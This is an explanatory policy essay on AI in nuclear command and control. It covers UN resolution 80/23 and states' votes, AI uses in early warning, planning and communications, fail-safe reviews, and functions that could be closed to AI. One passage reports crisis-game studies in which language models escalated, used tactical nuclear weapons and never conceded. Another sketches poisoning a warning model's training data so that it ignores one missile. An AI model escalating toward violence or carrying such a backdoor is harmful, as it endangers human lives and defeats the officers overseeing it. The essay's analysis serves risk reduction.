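Physical separation is the easiest of these to demonstrate, because engineers can show that two systems are not connected without revealing how the warning software works. But separation would not have prevented the mistaken launch in the example, because an officer passed the model's page to the president. Checking the steps that inform a decision requires evidence of how people behave.

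Exercises could provide some of that evidence. A command could insert false AI assessments into its drills and count how many the officers rejected. The auditors could see the results even if a rival could not. If officers caught all 40 false assessments in a series of drills, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. It could be higher in a real crisis, because officers in a drill may suspect a test.

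## The UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and the functions it reaches

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It calls for human control over all of NC3, whereas Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution.

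### What the four paragraphs ask for

Mexico proposed the resolution with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the United Nations. Mexico had begun consulting other governments in July 2025. When it introduced the draft in October, it assured them that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new mechanism, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

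The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that AI could distort the information behind a decision to launch and leave less time to respond. It lists technical faults such as malfunction, intrusion and "hallucinations" (false output presented as fact). It also quotes the Biden–Xi statement and the broader promise that Britain, France and the United States made in a 2022 paper, though it does not credit the United States. The only benefits of AI it mentions are for nuclear disarmament, such as better verification.

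Four operative paragraphs follow. Paragraph 1 demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It applies to every such system, with or without AI, but doesn't define control or oversight. An officer who watches a screen while software discards sensor readings is overseeing the software, but it is much less clear that he controls it, because he never sees the discarded readings.

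Paragraph 2 urges nuclear-weapon states that have not already done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control and stating that systems using AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. A government could affirm human control in one sentence, but operationalizing it would require procedures. The paragraph also invites these states to tell other governments about their measures, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". In UN documents, "nuclear-weapon States" usually means the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could argue that paragraph 2 does not address them.

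Paragraph 3 calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in existing forums. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

"Demands" is a strong word for a resolution that is legally only a recommendation. The resolution is also poor evidence of customary law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that earlier Assembly resolutions did not prove a legal ban, partly because many states had opposed them or abstained. The states whose conduct this resolution concerns all withheld their support.

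### The vote and the reasons

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted no, along with six nuclear-armed states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). A month earlier, the disarmament committee had approved the draft by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

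| Nuclear-armed state | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, United States | Against | The text does not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None known |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the other recognised nuclear powers |
| India | Abstained | The concepts need more work, AI may improve NC3, and a whole technology should not be stigmatised |
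| Pakistan | Abstained | The text leaves out AI risks beyond NC3 and overlooks differences in how states run and disclose their systems |

The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) gives India's reasons, and RSIS reports the others. France delivered an *Explanation of vote* (2025) for itself, Britain and the United States.

The three allies have a point about benefits. Switzerland voted for the resolution but agreed that it could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance. Still, that omission is a weak reason to vote against human control, especially for Britain and France, since the preamble quotes their own promise. The resolution's scope may have bothered them more. Their promise covers actions "critical to" a nuclear decision, while paragraph 1 covers whole systems. Software that reroutes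 a routine message around a broken relay without human approval would be consistent with the promise but perhaps not the resolution. RSIS suggests that the states voting no wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

Accepting Russia's reason would postpone the subject indefinitely, since the five recognised nuclear powers have no public agreement on AI. Pakistan's reason is the most substantial, because some of the most serious risks do lie outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

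Egypt voted yes but regretted that the sponsors had made the draft much less ambitious to try to win over the nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back".

### What happened in autumn 2026

The subject was on the agenda, but it is unclear whether anyone proposed a follow-up. No new draft or vote seems to have drawn public attention by early December. India told the disarmament committee on 19 October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India took the same position when it abstained.

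At the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 75 states also called on the nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons fully under human control and warned about AI in nuclear command, ETV Bharat reported on 5 December. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries attended.

### Where AI enters the system

The resolution's effect would depend on what software does in each part of NC3, and governments publish little about that. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, relied partly on technical journals, press reports and industry sources for its survey of China, India and the United States because official policy was unclear. Automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), so even an official statement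 that a command "uses AI" could refer to an old program with fixed rules or to a new language model.

**Early warning.** American companies and agencies have described projects to filter out false missile tracks and combine sensor data. Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network compared how American, Chinese and Russian sources discuss AI, and *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces her comparison. Sources from all three countries express interest in better early warning, and the Russian sources also express interest in predicting damage. This is evidence that specialists want these capabilities, but not that their armed forces have installed them. No government seems to have said publicly that it now uses a trained model to judge whether a nuclear attack is under way.

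US Strategic Command has been most open about intelligence fusion. In October 2024 its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. By March 2026 the command was calling AI integral to its mission. Like every other combatant command, it was also using the Maven Smart System, but what it uses the system for is not public.

Maven shows how hard it is to tell where NC3 begins. If it reported that mobile missile launchers had left their base, an officer preparing a conventional strike and an officer briefing the president on a possible nuclear attack could both read the report. A government could say that paragraph 1 doesn't apply to Maven because it is not a nuclear command system, even though its output had reached the president.

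**Planning.** Software can make calculations that have a right answer staff can check, such as when bombers must meet their tankers. It can also rank the president's options, which depends on judgements about what an enemy will do next. Chinese sources in Saltini's comparison describe command and decision-making as a major area for military AI. Russian sources say that AI already supports daily activities and combat management, and describe a use for it in planning retaliation. The United States has expressed interest in decision support for planning, but has not said publicly whether any model helps choose nuclear targets.

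**Communications.** A model could predict which radio or satellite links will fail and send orders by another route. Few governments have commented on this use. A routing fault might delay an order, which weakens deterrence. The danger is different if a model validates orders, because it might accept a forged one, and section 1638 addresses that danger.

Cyber defence shows why it is difficult to require human control everywhere. Software that learns a network's normal traffic can spot an intruder faster than people can. If the intruder spreads within seconds, requiring an officer to approve each response may defeat the software's purpose. But if the software isolates a suspicious computer by itself, it could cut off a radar feed during a crisis, and officers might mistake the loss of data for a sign of attack.

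Even less information is available about nuclear-armed states other than the United States, China and Russia. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, partly because political leaders control the weapons so closely. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan do not appear to have published an account of AI use by function.

The resolution may also not cover the weapons themselves. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* described nuclear command and autonomous nuclear-weapon systems as the most likely early uses of AI. During the committee's 2025 session, the American delegate complained that Russia was testing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. It would be hard to contact for a long time after launch. Any software that steers it is part of the weapon and not clearly part of the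 command system.

### Risks that remain when a human decides

A false assessment can still mislead a president who decides personally. RSIS warns that an enemy could deliberately cause a false assessment by tampering with a model's training data. If an intruder labelled a hundred recordings of a certain missile as harmless, the model might learn to ignore only that missile. Testers would miss the flaw unless their tests happened to include that missile.

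In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), the European Leadership Network argues that the risks and benefits are closely connected because both follow from the same technical attributes. Speed is one such attribute. Suppose a president has ten minutes to act on a warning, and staff need four of them to assess it and two to brief him. He has four minutes left to decide. If software cuts the assessment to one minute, he has seven. But if planners then move the deadline four minutes earlier, so that more missiles can leave their silos before an attack arrives, he has three minutes, one less than he had without the software.

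Conventional forces create a separate risk, as Su and colleagues point out, if they use AI to find hidden submarines and mobile missiles. The number of weapons in hiding matters a great deal:

| Chance of finding any one submarine | Chance of finding the only one at sea | Chance of finding all four at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% |

These figures are hypothetical and treat each search as independent. In practice, a sensor that works against one submarine probably works against its sister ships, so a larger fleet would be less safe than the last column suggests. Finding a submarine is also easier than sinking it, but a government that keeps only one or two at sea might doubt its ability to retaliate long before a rival could destroy them.

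In a conventional attack of roughly this kind on 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit Russian bombers, including nuclear-capable types, at several air bases. Ukraine's security service said some drones switched to AI guidance along a planned route after losing their signal. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that damage to nuclear forces need not lead to nuclear war. A country that lost the only submarine it had at sea might react differently.

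### Language models in crisis games

The best-known experiments on AI and escalation test what language models do when they make the decisions themselves. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could choose among 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a base version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

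All five models escalated at some point, often unpredictably. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers scored actions by severity, giving 60 points for a nuclear attack and 4 for posturing. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 in the scenario that began without a crisis. The base version of GPT-4 was the most erratic and violent. These models are now several generations old.

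Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end and far more aggressive in games with a known deadline.

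These two experiments don't show that newer models are more warlike, because their setups differed. Rivera's countries could spend 14 days trading and negotiating, while Payne put two nuclear powers into a confrontation and gave them a series of increasingly severe nuclear actions to choose from. Payne also ran only 21 games, between three models. Even if these were a random sample of such crises, which they aren't really, the true rate of nuclear use could be as low as 76 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

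A deeper limit is that the models were playing characters in a text game, where nobody would die if they were wrong. They may have used nuclear weapons because stories about nuclear crises often include nuclear use. A high rate of nuclear use also means little unless we know how often people would use nuclear weapons in the same game. And the games test letting a language model decide on a launch, which no government has announced it will do.

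The deadline result still matters for a model that only gives advice, because a real nuclear crisis has a deadline. A command could test its own planning software by running the same crisis 100 times with a deadline and 100 times without, and counting how often the model recommends an attack as its first option. If the count were 10 without a deadline and 40 with one, officers would know that the software becomes more aggressive when the president has the least time to question it. They can't learn this about their own model and instructions from published games.

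### Fail-safe reviews and functions closed to AI

A fail-safe review examines a country's nuclear forces and command systems for ways in which an accident, a false warning or an unauthorised act could lead to nuclear use. In 1990 US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney commissioned one, chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. In the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress required another independent review, covering the weapons, NC3 and the warning system. Little is public about its results.

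Such reviews have a practical advantage over treaties because a government can begin one without trusting anyone or showing a rival its software, and it benefits from fixing its own faults even if the rival does nothing. Reviews also suit AI in one respect, since reviewers can trace data from the sensor to the president and find every point at which a model changes it.

Secrecy makes a review acceptable but limits its value to other governments. Russia and China don't seem to have announced comparable reviews, and if they did, American officials would have to trust the results without being able to check them. A review also goes out of date when engineers retrain a warning model, so a government would have to decide which changes require a new review, as the Pentagon already must for autonomous weapons.

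Another proposal is for nuclear-armed states to agree on functions that they will close to AI. Arms-control advocates have suggested some candidates, such as choosing nuclear targets, but the governments have not published a joint list. One might look like this:

| Function | Possible rule | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising a launch or validating the order | Closed to AI | Few states would object, so the rule changes little |
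| Ranking nuclear options for a leader | Closed to AI | Staff would need longer to prepare options in a crisis |
| Judging whether an attack is under way | AI may advise, but officers also receive one sensor source that no model has processed | Keeping a separate source costs money and staff time |
| Routing messages | Open, with a manual backup | A fault could still delay an order |
| Defending networks | Open, but software may not cut off warning data by itself | An intruder could do more damage while officers decide |

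The rule on warning would do the most good because it would preserve the kind of independent check that exposed the false alarm of 1979. It would also address the Western complaint about the UN resolution, since it would still allow the use of AI to improve warning.

Any such list has to define AI. In this context, RSIS uses the term for systems trained on large datasets, not those that follow rules written in advance. A ban based on that definition would permit a fully automatic launch system with fixed rules, which could be at least as dangerous as a trained one. Barring all software that runs without human supervision from the listed functions would close this loophole, but might also ban programs that have worked for decades.

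Outsiders would struggle to check compliance, as they do with the national promises of human control. India and Pakistan, which have much less warning time than the United States, could also see a rule that slows their staff as a threat to their ability to respond at all.
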